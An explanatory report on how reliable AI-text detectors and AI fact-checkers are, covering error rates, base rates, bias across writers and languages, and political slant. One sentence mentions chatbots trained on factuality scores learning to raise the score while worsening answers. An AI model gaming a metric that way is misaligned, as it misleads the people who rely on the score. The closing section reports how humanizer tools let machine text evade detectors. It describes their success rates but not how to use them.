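The chance that an "AI" label on a student's essay is right depends on how often the detector flags human writing, how much machine writing it catches, and how common machine writing is in that class. Researchers can measure the first two on texts whose origin they know, and the best commercial detectors now do very well on such tests. But benchmarks can't measure how many students in a particular class used a chatbot, and because of that number, the same detector's flags can be almost always right in one class and wrong half the time in another.

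### Tests on texts of known origin

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: novel excerpts, news articles, blog posts, résumés, product reviews and restaurant reviews. Four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of about the same length. Jabarian and Imas then ran all the passages through three commercial detectors and a free one, a RoBERTa classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5 and the range across the four language models.

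| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa missed little because it flagged nearly everything. It is also very old, so its failure says little about newer free detectors.

Detectors made more errors on shorter texts. For this comparison, Jabarian and Imas gave each detector the threshold that best separated human from machine text in each genre. On novel excerpts averaging almost 1,000 words, no commercial detector wrongly flagged more than 0.5% of the human-written passages. On product reviews of about 80 words, the rates were 0.5% for Pangram, 1.7% for Originality.ai and 2.4% for GPTZero. These are best-case figures, because they chose the thresholds using the same passages they scored. Pangram's best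 threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a customer could not have known either value in advance.

On passages under 50 words, the false positive rate in the worst genre was 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. Originality.ai did not score some of these passages. Pangram missed 22% of the very short news items written by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed 44%. Those two rates are probably based on only nine items, because every percentage for that genre is a multiple of one ninth.

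A score of 0.5 means different things in different products, so comparing detectors at one threshold is unfair. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest that an organisation first decide the highest false positive rate it can tolerate, which they call a policy cap. It then sets each detector's threshold so that the false positive rate on human texts stays within the cap, and compares how much machine text each detector misses.

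| False positives allowed | Pangram misses | Originality.ai misses | GPTZero misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.8% to 23.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.4% to 13.7% | 0.2% to 2.9% |

GPTZero's 100% arises because about 14 human passages, 0.7% of the total, received its highest score. Any threshold that flagged anything would also flag those passages, so GPTZero could meet the stricter cap only by flagging nothing.

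GPTZero objected that the researchers had used the average of its probabilities for individual sentences instead of its probability for the whole document. The company reran the test using its document labels and a model from December 2025. It reported one false positive among the 1,992 human passages and 52 misses among the 7,968 AI passages, compared with one false positive and 85 misses for Pangram. The company has an obvious interest in the result, and the newer model may explain part of the improvement. But the objection is reasonable, and the 100% figure probably had more to do with the researchers' choice of score than with the product. A university that connects a detector to its own systems could easily make the same mistake.

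Epoch AI used newer models and a harder task in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 established authors. All dated from before 2022, and they were split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. In the imitation test, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style. In the plain test, each model received only a short request on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

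| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| AI passages missed, plain request | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| AI passages missed, imitation | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Scientific imitations missed | 25 of 99 (25%) | 24 of 99 (24%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, about one in ten of the fiction passages. Among the imitations, Pangram missed Gemini's scientific ones most often, 16 of 33. Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict on an AI passage as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower the miss rate on imitations to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

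### What zero errors can prove

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, but their true false positive rates could still be above zero. If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of human texts, the chance that it flags none of 495 independent ones is (1 − *p*)⁴⁹⁵. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 0.6%, so the test rules out rates well above 0.6% with reasonable confidence, but not lower ones. For any test without errors, dividing 3 by the number of texts gives roughly this limit.

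The passages weren't fully independent, because each author supplied five. If one writer's style looks machine-made to a detector, several of that writer's passages may trigger it. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample size:

effective sample = passages ÷ (1 + (passages per author − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the correlation between results for the same author. If *r* is 0.25, the 495 passages count as about 248 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 1.2%. If an author's five passages always get the same result, the effective sample size is 99, the number of authors, and the limit is 3%. Nobody can estimate *r* from a test with no errors. By the same approximation, supporting a claimed rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent human texts with no false flags.

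### Error rates on real submissions and web pages

Organisations that kept old documents can measure false positives on their own material, because almost nobody used a chatbot before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) does this with applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. The table gives the range of false positive rates across the 2020, 2021 and 2022 admissions cycles.

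| What counts as a flag | Per essay | Per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0% to 0.1% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4% to 2.8% | 6.3% to 11.9% |
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.5% to 1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.0% to 1.6% | 4.7% to 6.8% |

The "AI" labels did about as well as in the benchmarks, but counting "Mixed" verdicts as flags raised Pangram's false-positive rate more than tenfold. Epoch AI's 495 human passages had produced no "Mixed" verdicts, so this increase could not have been predicted from that benchmark.

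The false-flag rate is higher per applicant than per essay because every essay is another chance of a false flag. If errors were independent, a rate of 1.4% per essay would give someone with five essays a 6.8% chance (1 − 0.986⁵) of at least one false flag, close to the 6.3% that Isley and colleagues found. A school that checks every assignment should expect the same effect over a year.

Detectors have a higher background rate of flags on web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used two free detectors: Binoculars, which measures how predictable the words are, and an open model from Pangram's developers. They set the English thresholds so that each detector would wrongly flag 1% of the human text in a benchmark. On 1.3 million English pages from before 2022, the open Pangram model flagged 4.5% and Binoculars flagged 3.0%. The open Pangram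 model flagged 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

Web pages contain menus, product lists and repeated templates that a benchmark of essays and articles may lack. The false positives clustered within websites, which suggests that templates triggered some of them. The two detectors also erred on different pages. Binoculars did worst on the shortest English pages, flagging 6.9% of them, while the open Pangram model did worst on the longest, flagging 5.9%.

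Pangram's commercial product did far better. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on a random sample of 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two, a false positive rate of 0.01%. With so few errors, the true rate could be a few times higher, and old web pages may also resemble the human texts that Pangram trains on. Even so, this is much stronger evidence of a very low false positive rate than a clean result on 495 passages. Detectors can differ enormously on the same material. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports false positive rates from 0% to 100% for 13 detectors on human academic manuscripts.

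Flags on recent documents are harder to interpret, because nobody knows which documents involved AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts of published papers. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of the 336 from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Chatbot use may well explain many of these flags, but academic style may also have changed, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

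Karr and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of each abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for permitted editing, but they prompted the model to rewrite the text, not just correct its grammar. The flags were right in that a machine had changed the wording, but under a rule that allows such help, acting on them would mean accusing people who had done nothing wrong.

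### Why short texts need their own thresholds

Many detectors average a score over all the words in a text. An average over 20 words varies more than one over 200, so more human texts stray past a fixed threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out the size of the effect. If a threshold gives a false positive rate of α at length n₀, and the average human score is the same at every length, then at length *n* the rate is

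1 − Φ(z √(n ÷ n₀))

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations between the average human score and the threshold at length n₀, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. If the false positive rate is 1% at length n₀, *z* is 2.33, and the rate rises to 5% at half that length and 12% at a quarter of it.

The researchers tested this with Binoculars on human text from Wikipedia, news stories and product reviews. A threshold meant to give 5% false positives at 200 tokens gave 16.7% at 50 tokens and 29.4% at 10. A simpler detector, which used only the average probability of the words, flagged 1% of human texts at 10 tokens. Its average score for human text fell as texts got shorter, so the threshold set for long texts became too strict and the detector caught less AI text.

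Their remedy is to collect human texts of each length and set a separate threshold for each length. Averaged over 300 random splits of the data, this held the false positive rate at about 5% at every length, but detection remained weak on short texts. At 10 tokens, Binoculars caught 10.5% of machine texts, about twice the share of human texts it flagged. It caught 21.6% at 50 tokens and 59% at 200.

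Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule for abstaining. If a detector's catch rate at some length is clearly below a chosen minimum, the tool reports that there isn't enough text. Only Binoculars at 200 tokens could give verdicts with a 50% minimum, and none of their three detectors could at any tested length when the minimum was 80%. These were older methods, and Pangram's results on passages under 50 words suggest that a trained commercial detector can do much better, but it also needs to be checked at each length separately.

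Even when a detector's threshold is set on texts of the same length, its false positive rate can vary with the type of text. At 50 tokens, the detector based on average word probability had a false positive rate of 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news, although the threshold gave about 5% for the mixture. A school that sets a threshold on long essays in one subject could get very different results on short answers in another.

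### From error rates to the worth of a flag

Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and a university runs it on 10,000 essays. If 10% are machine-written, the detector catches 900 of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human essays, so 900 of the 990 flags, or 91%, are correct. If only 1% are machine-written, it catches 90 of 100 and wrongly flags 99 of 9,900, so more than half of the flags are on essays written by humans.

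| Machine-written | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 90 | 1 | 99% |

The general formula, which *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also applies to detectors of AI-made images, is

positive predictive value = (base rate × share caught) ÷ (base rate × share caught + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

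When machine writing is rare, lowering the false positive rate helps much more than catching more machine text. In the 1% case, raising the share caught from 90% to 100% raises the positive predictive value only from 48% to 50%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% raises it to 99%.

This is why the uncertainty in Epoch AI's error-free result matters. Suppose 1% of essays are machine-written and a detector catches all plainly prompted text. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, 99% of its flags would be right. With a rate of 0.6%, 63% would be right, and with 3%, only 25%. A detector with any of those rates could have made no errors on the 495 passages, though 3% is plausible only if each author's passages nearly always get the same result.

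*Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that a score of "98% AI" can be the probability that a machine wrote an essay only if a base rate is assumed. Suppose the developer calibrated the score on a set of texts, half of them machine-written. A score of 98% then means odds of 49 to 1 that a machine wrote the essay. In a class where 1% of essays are machine-written, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score gives odds of 49 to 99, or a probability of 33%.

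The overseer rarely knows the base rate, but can estimate it from the share of texts that the detector flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (share caught − false positive rate)

In the third row of the table, the detector flags 189 of 10,000 essays, or 1.89%. Subtracting the 1% expected from human essays leaves 0.89%, and dividing by 89% gives a base rate of 1%. The estimate is fragile when the flag rate is close to the false positive rate. If the true false positive rate were 1.9%, 189 flags would be consistent with no cheating. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page, and estimated that 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

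In the admissions data, GPTZero labelled 29.4% of the 2025 essays "AI" with high confidence, and its false positive rate in the older cycles never exceeded 0.3%. If that rate still held in 2025, at most about 1% of the flags were wrong (0.3 ÷ 29.4). For Pangram, if "Mixed" labels also count as flags, as many as 8% could be wrong. Flags were reliable in this setting because AI use had become so common. Despite a ban, 56% of the 2025 applicants had at least one essay labelled "AI" with high confidence.

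A high base rate makes the absence of a flag less reassuring. In the first row of the table, 500 of the 5,450 unflagged essays (9%) are machine-written. The share will be higher if students ask chatbots to imitate their earlier work.

Permitted editing can make a flag weaker evidence of a breach of the rules, even if the detector never flags purely human text. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 essays are entirely machine-written and another 2,000 had their prose improved with the teacher's permission. Pangram would flag about 974 of the first group and 1,288 of the second at the rates Karr and colleagues measured on the older abstracts. Only 43% of the flags would be on essays that broke the rules.

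### Adding a second detector

A cautious university might act only when two detectors agree. If each catches 90% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag 81% of machine texts and only 0.01% of human ones. If 1% of essays are machine-written, 10,000 essays would produce 81 correct flags and about one wrong flag.

But multiplying the two error rates is correct only if the detectors' mistakes are independent, and both detectors may react to the same thing, such as a formulaic style. If the second also flags half of the human essays that the first wrongly flagged, about 50 false flags remain alongside the 81 correct ones. A double flag is then right 62% of the time, compared with 48% for a single flag and 99% if the mistakes were independent.

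Visokay and colleagues tested whether two detectors make independent errors, using 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. The open Pangram model and Binoculars flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the total of about 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. This is good evidence that combining a trained classifier with a predictability method can remove most false positives on web pages. The result may not hold for student essays, which lack the templates that seem to have caused some of the errors.

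Misses were less independent, especially between two products from the same developer. On a benchmark of 2,891 machine-written English texts, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that the open Pangram model had missed, but 4% of those the open model had caught. These rates imply that both missed about 290 texts, compared with about 100 if their misses had been unrelated. A second detector will therefore catch fewer of the first one's misses than their separate error rates suggest. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their main estimate because including it would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

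Requiring agreement also reduces the share of machine text caught. On the older abstracts that Gemini had rewritten or newly written, Pangram missed 19% and GPTZero 44%, so the pair could agree on at most 56%. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that requiring at least two detectors to flag an image, instead of one, cut the false positive rate from 28% to 2%. Requiring the two most dissimilar detectors to agree produced no false positives but caught only 15 of 200 AI-made images.

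## Checking for unequal errors across writers, languages and politics

A detector can have a low false positive rate overall and still wrongly flag one group of writers far more often than others. Suppose a college runs a detector on 1,000 essays that students wrote without AI. It wrongly flags 9 of the 900 essays by native English speakers (1%) and 10 of the 100 by non-native speakers (10%). The overall rate is only 1.9%, but more than half of the false flags fall on the tenth of essays written by non-native speakers. The college can discover this only by calculating the rate for each group. Fact-checking scores can also be wrong more often in one language or about one political party.

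### The 2023 finding about non-native writers

The best-known evidence comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, a test of English, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American essays as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had more predictable wording than the rest. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

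A gap that large can't be chance, even with only 91 essays. But the groups differed in age and task as well as first language, and text length may also have mattered. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports Turnitin's reply that its own detector showed a significant gap only on texts below its recommended 300-word minimum.

People still quote these results as if they described today's tools, and sometimes misquote them. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) says that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), explains that 98% is the share flagged by at least one of the seven detectors.

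*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is much lower than 61%, but still far too high for a college to act on the results. Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to how predictable the wording was, so something else must have caused the remaining gap.

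The main part of their study was about Czech, where the original explanation doesn't hold. Essays by non-native speakers were less predictable than those by native speakers, probably because grammar mistakes are hard for a language model to predict and are easy to make in Czech. Plagramme flagged 2 of 100 non-native essays and 1 of 100 native ones. Those samples are large enough to rule out anything like the 2023 result, but too small to exclude a modest bias.

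### How to audit a detector

An audit needs texts that members of each group certainly wrote without AI, such as supervised exams or essays from before ChatGPT. Flag rates on recent texts are not enough, because groups may differ in how much they use AI. In the 2025 admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Most of this gap probably reflects a real difference in AI use, because the researchers found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants in the essays from before ChatGPT. For some groups, nobody has collected enough suitable texts. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, the existing evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI is anecdotal.

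The auditor should then apply the threshold the organisation uses, and keep it the same for every group. Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, set each detector's threshold at a false positive rate of 5% before comparing groups. They used essays by 2,569 people, mostly learners of English in Asia, who all wrote on the same two topics. Proficiency and language background affected the accuracy of nearly every detector, while the effects of gender and academic field depended on the detector.

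Li and Wan calculated accuracy over human essays and AI essays together, with the AI imitating writers from each group. Low accuracy for a group could mean that the detector wrongly flagged its members' essays or missed the AI essays written in their style. Only wrongful flags would harm honest students, so an audit should report each group's false positive rate separately from its overall accuracy.

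Differences in essay length and topic can also create a gap between groups. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of short essays and 0.5% of long ones, whoever wrote them. If 800 of 1,000 learners' essays are short, it wrongly flags 41 of the 1,000. If only 200 of 1,000 native speakers' essays are short, it wrongly flags 14. Comparing essays of similar length would show that the detector treats the two groups alike, and that a minimum length would remove most of the problem. But until the college sets one, learners are almost three times as likely to be wrongly flagged. An audit should therefore report the raw gap to show who is harmed, along with the gap after adjusting for length and topic to help explain why.

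The closest match for a text is another version of the same text. *Style as a Confound* uses 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each paired with a version that a professional editor had polished. Most of the documents date from before ChatGPT. Among these older documents, editing reduced the share falsely flagged by the detector MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%, but increased the share falsely flagged by Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%. If detectors simply penalised non-native English, editing should have reduced the false flags for both.

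This is good evidence that detectors react to style, and that advice such as "have your English checked" could help a writer with one detector and hurt them with another. But the effects were often small, and the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in how scores changed. The false positive rates are less informative because the researchers applied a threshold of 0.5 to all 13 detectors without adjusting it, which helps explain why some flagged nearly everything. They tested no commercial products.

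Small groups need an interval around the measured rate. In each row of this table, the detector wrongly flags 2% of a group's texts.

| Human texts from the group | Wrongly flagged | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 200 | 4 | 0.5% to 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 1.6% to 2.4% |

With 50 texts, a college couldn't tell an excellent detector from one that wrongly flags a tenth of the group. Comparing two groups takes even more data, about 1,100 texts from each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 2% and 4%. Li and Wan's study included only 73 native speakers.

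When an auditor checks many groups, some gaps in error rates will appear by chance. An auditor who makes 64 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect about three false alarms even if the detector's error rates are the same for every group.

### English learners in newer tests

In the largest audit of this kind, *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2026) tested 16 publicly available detectors, counting variants separately, on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. The essays came with data on each student's gender, race or ethnicity, economic status, and whether they were learning English. They used regression to estimate the effect of each attribute on the detectors' errors, controlling for the other attributes and for the length and predictability of the text.

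The analysis covered 64 comparisons, one for each pairing of detector and attribute, and used a strict significance threshold to allow for the number of tests. The effect was both statistically significant and large enough to account for at least 5% of the regression's predictive power in only 12 of them. Gender and race had little effect in this analysis. Economic status mattered more, but some detectors were more likely to flag poorer students and others richer ones.

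The most consistent result was that 12 of the 16 detectors gave English learners' essays higher average AI scores. For nine of those 12, the gap was under 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the other three, it was large enough to matter, between 0.13 and 0.18. But two of those three, Zippy and a version of DeTeCtive, did worse than chance at separating human essays from machine ones, so schools shouldn't use them regardless of bias. Across all 16, the better detectors tended to show less bias.

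The regression may understate the harm to learners. If a detector flags their writing because the wording is predictable, holding predictability constant removes part of the effect the audit is meant to measure.

Considering race in combination with other attributes changed the results. Among English learners, seven detectors were significantly more likely to flag non-White students, but only one was significantly more likely to flag White students. These counts probably overstate the contrast, because there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners, which made a gap of the same size much easier to detect in the larger group. In the version of DeTeCtive with the largest gap, errors were about 15 points above average for non-White male learners and 10 points above average for White male learners from poorer families.

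Averaging results across all non-White students hides differences between groups. Most detectors were more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students and less likely to flag essays by Black students.

Stowe and colleagues also asked three experts to sort human essays from machine-written ones. The experts were 45% to 53% accurate, about what guessing would give, and showed no significant bias against any group. This is weak evidence that people are fairer than software, because each expert judged only about 230 to 320 texts. With so few texts, even an 18-point difference in how one expert treated richer and poorer students wasn't statistically significant.

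All 16 detectors in this study were public, so its results may not apply to the products that schools buy. The best 2026 evidence on commercial products is the study of admissions essays, where the "AI" labels from GPTZero and Pangram had low false positive rates. Isley and colleagues found no sign that applicants who had taken the English tests TOEFL or IELTS were at greater risk of being falsely flagged.

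That comparison could easily have missed a small difference, though it would have revealed a gap like the one from 2023. Across all six years, 1,580 applicants submitted language test scores. If half of them applied before ChatGPT, GPTZero's average rate of 0.8% per applicant would mean about six false flags, too few to confidently tell that rate from one twice as high. These applicants also wrote English well enough to apply to an American master's programme, so the result is weak evidence about beginners.

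The leading commercial detectors therefore seem to have largely solved the problem for proficient writers of English. The Plagramme result is reason enough for a school to run its own audit if it is checking weaker writers or shorter texts, or using a less well-known detector.

### Languages the detector was not built for

A detector that works well in English can fail completely in another language. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) tested five popular public detectors, all trained on English, on Kazakh text. The human-written passages came from encyclopedia articles, news, other web pages and student work, all written before ChatGPT was released. The table gives results at the detectors' default thresholds.

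| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Student reports and essays wrongly flagged | Machine passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMR | 81.4% | 70.4% | 52.2% |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 79.6% | 68.6% |
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 33.3% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 11.8% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| HC3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The detector TMR flagged human writing more often than machine writing. If 5% of submitted texts were machine-written, 97% of its flags would be wrong. HC3 had no false positives, but only because it flagged nothing. Desklib was the best detector in the benchmark that Stowe and colleagues ran on American essays, with an AUROC of 0.994, but on Kazakh its AUROC was 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

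Changing the threshold didn't help these detectors because they could barely tell human and machine-written Kazakh text apart. When Ozaman set each one to flag 1% of a separate sample of human Kazakh text, none flagged more than 1.3% of the machine-written passages.

Training on Kazakh worked much better. One model trained this way still flagged 7.6% of human passages at its default threshold. Resetting the threshold with 391 human passages cut this to 0.8%. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.1% to 3.7%, partly because 391 passages are too few to set a 1% threshold precisely. At the new threshold, the model still caught 98.8% of text from the chatbots it had trained on, but only 47% of text from KazLLM, a model built in Kazakhstan.

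Flagging rates also varied with genre and length. The GPT-2 detector flagged 7% of encyclopedia passages but 23% of student work. When Ozaman cut passages to 50 words, Fakespot's flagging rate rose to 88%, while TMR's fell to 14%. A Kazakh teacher would have learned very little about how a detector performs on short student essays from its average over a mixed collection.

In a fresh sample of 52 human passages, Ozaman, a native speaker, judged only 33 to be sound Kazakh text. Most of the others were broken or cut off, and some read like machine translation. But TMR flagged 28 of the 33 sound passages, so the poor ones don't explain its failure.

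Ozaman tested no commercial detectors. GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai did not list Kazakh as a supported language in October 2026. Turnitin produces no AI report for languages it doesn't support, which is safer than giving a score with no evidence behind it. One vendor used by Kazakh universities advertises AI detection in Kazakh, with false positives "reduced to 1%". A university could check that claim by running the tool on a few hundred of its own essays written before ChatGPT was released.

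### Fact-checking across languages

Language models also make more mistakes when they check claims in some languages than in others. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) asked five models to judge 61,514 professionally fact-checked claims in 30 languages from memory. GPT-3.5's error rate was 12.5% in Dutch and 17% in German, but 46% in Arabic and 50% in Serbian. After allowing for the topic, age and type of claim, the odds of a correct verdict in Arabic were still less than half those in English.

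The claims differed between languages, so some of the gap may come from what fact-checkers in each country chose to check. The models are also old. GPT-4o, the best of them, was 73% accurate, and current models that can search would probably do much better in every language. These error rates are useful mainly as a warning that an English benchmark doesn't establish accuracy in other languages.

Refusals need to be checked separately from accuracy. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, compared with 10% for the smallest Llama model. Suppose a checker is right in 90% of its verdicts in both English and Serbian, but gives a verdict on 80% of English claims and only 40% of Serbian ones. Despite the equal accuracy, an English-speaking moderator gets 72 correct verdicts per 100 claims and a Serbian-speaking one gets 36.

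Confidence scores can also mean different things in different languages. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this with exam questions that people had translated from English into 14 other languages. They tested fairly small versions of eight model families, including the five in the table.

| Model | Calibration error, English | Calibration error, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
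|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 points | 23.1 points | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 points | 26.2 points | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 points | 13.7 points | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Aya | 20.7 points | 26.8 points | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 points | 27.2 points | 0.65 | 0.56 |

LLaMA3's confidence was fairly accurate in English and much too low in the other languages, while Aya was overconfident in all of them. Qwen3, whose training text covered 119 languages, had only a small gap between English and the rest. This suggests that poor calibration outside English results from how developers train their models, and that they can largely avoid it. But outside English, all eight models were worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, including Olmo3, whose calibration was slightly better there.

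Calibration and AUROC can also rank languages in opposite orders. Srey and colleagues tested the same true and false statements in eight languages. Their method was better calibrated in Hindi, with an error of 6 points compared with 16 in English, but it was better at separating true statements from false ones in English, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.58 in Hindi. Its Brier score in Hindi was 0.248, almost the same as the 0.25 a tool would get by giving every statement a 50% chance of being true.

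An organisation that works in several languages should therefore label a sample of verdicts in each and check both calibration and AUROC. If only calibration is poor, a separate correction for that language can fix it. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, people should check all the verdicts in that language.

### Political slant

If a fact-checking tool flags more claims from one party than from another, it may be biased, or that party may have made more false claims. Suppose a tool catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, whichever party they come from. Parties A and B each make 1,000 claims, and 300 of A's and 150 of B's are false. The tool flags 310 claims from A and 205 from B, even though its error rates are the same for both.

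Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 American election. Twitter later suspended conservative users much more often than liberal ones. But the conservative users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans rated the sites. The difference in suspensions therefore doesn't prove bias or rule it out.

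More direct evidence of slant comes from language models' ratings of news sources. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate news outlets. The models' ratings agreed closely with one another (an average rank correlation of 0.79) but only moderately with those of human experts (0.50). With default settings, all nine models showed a liberal bias in rating American outlets. When a model was told to act as a partisan, its ratings shifted strongly towards that side.

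Because the models tend to agree, an overseer who asks a second model may only get the first one's slant again. Assigned roles also affect the ratings, so an audit has to cover the finished product, including any hidden instructions from the company that runs it. But these models are now old, and a slant in rating outlets doesn't establish a slant in verdicts on individual claims. The slant could affect those verdicts if a checker uses the ratings to decide which search results to trust.

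To test the verdicts themselves, an auditor needs true and false claims from each side, with labels that people from both sides accept. The auditor then compares how often the tool rejects each side's true claims and accepts its false ones. The auditor needs to control for topic here too. In the study by Saju and colleagues, GPT-3.5 got 37% of claims about the economy and environment wrong, but 22% of those about health. A party that talked mostly about the economy would therefore receive more wrong verdicts even from a tool with no political leaning.

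Paired claims can remove much of this difficulty. An auditor can take a statement such as "Unemployment fell during the governor's first term", write one version about a Democrat and one about a Republican for whom the official figures show the same thing, and check whether the tool's verdict or confidence differs. A single difference could be random, so the auditor should use a few hundred pairs and run each one several times. If the differences consistently favour one party, the tool is responding to the politician's party and not just to the evidence.

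## How scores hold up against deliberate manipulation

Most of the error rates so far come from texts that nobody had altered to fool the tool. But a student can run a chatbot's essay through software that disguises it, and a company can publish false pages so that an automated fact-checker accepts a claim about its product. Even without any intent to cheat, a developer who trains a chatbot to earn a high factuality score may teach it to raise the score in ways that make its answers worse.

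### Disguising machine text

A "humanizer" is a program that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Karr and colleagues tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on scientific abstracts, then ran the abstracts through a humanizer called Undetectable AI and tested the detectors again. Among the older abstracts that Gemini had rewritten or written from scratch, the share that Pangram missed rose from 19% to 98.5%, and the share that GPTZero missed rose from 44% to 96%. Results for the newer abstracts were similar. Pangram had flagged most of the older abstracts when Gemini only improved their prose, so a writer who openly used permitted help was far more likely to be flagged than one who disguised AI-written text. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanizer changed the abstracts' meaning.

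Results differ widely between humanizers, and between tests of the same one. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined the output of 11 commercial humanizers on 33 AI-written texts, including essays, business emails and news articles. Seven commercial detectors had scored every output. Their average probability that a human wrote the text ranged from 0.13 for Undetectable AI to 0.96 for the highest-scoring humanizer. The detectors may have improved since the earlier test, or Undetectable AI may work better on abstracts than on emails. Either way, a miss rate for humanized text means little without the name and version of both the humanizer and the detector.

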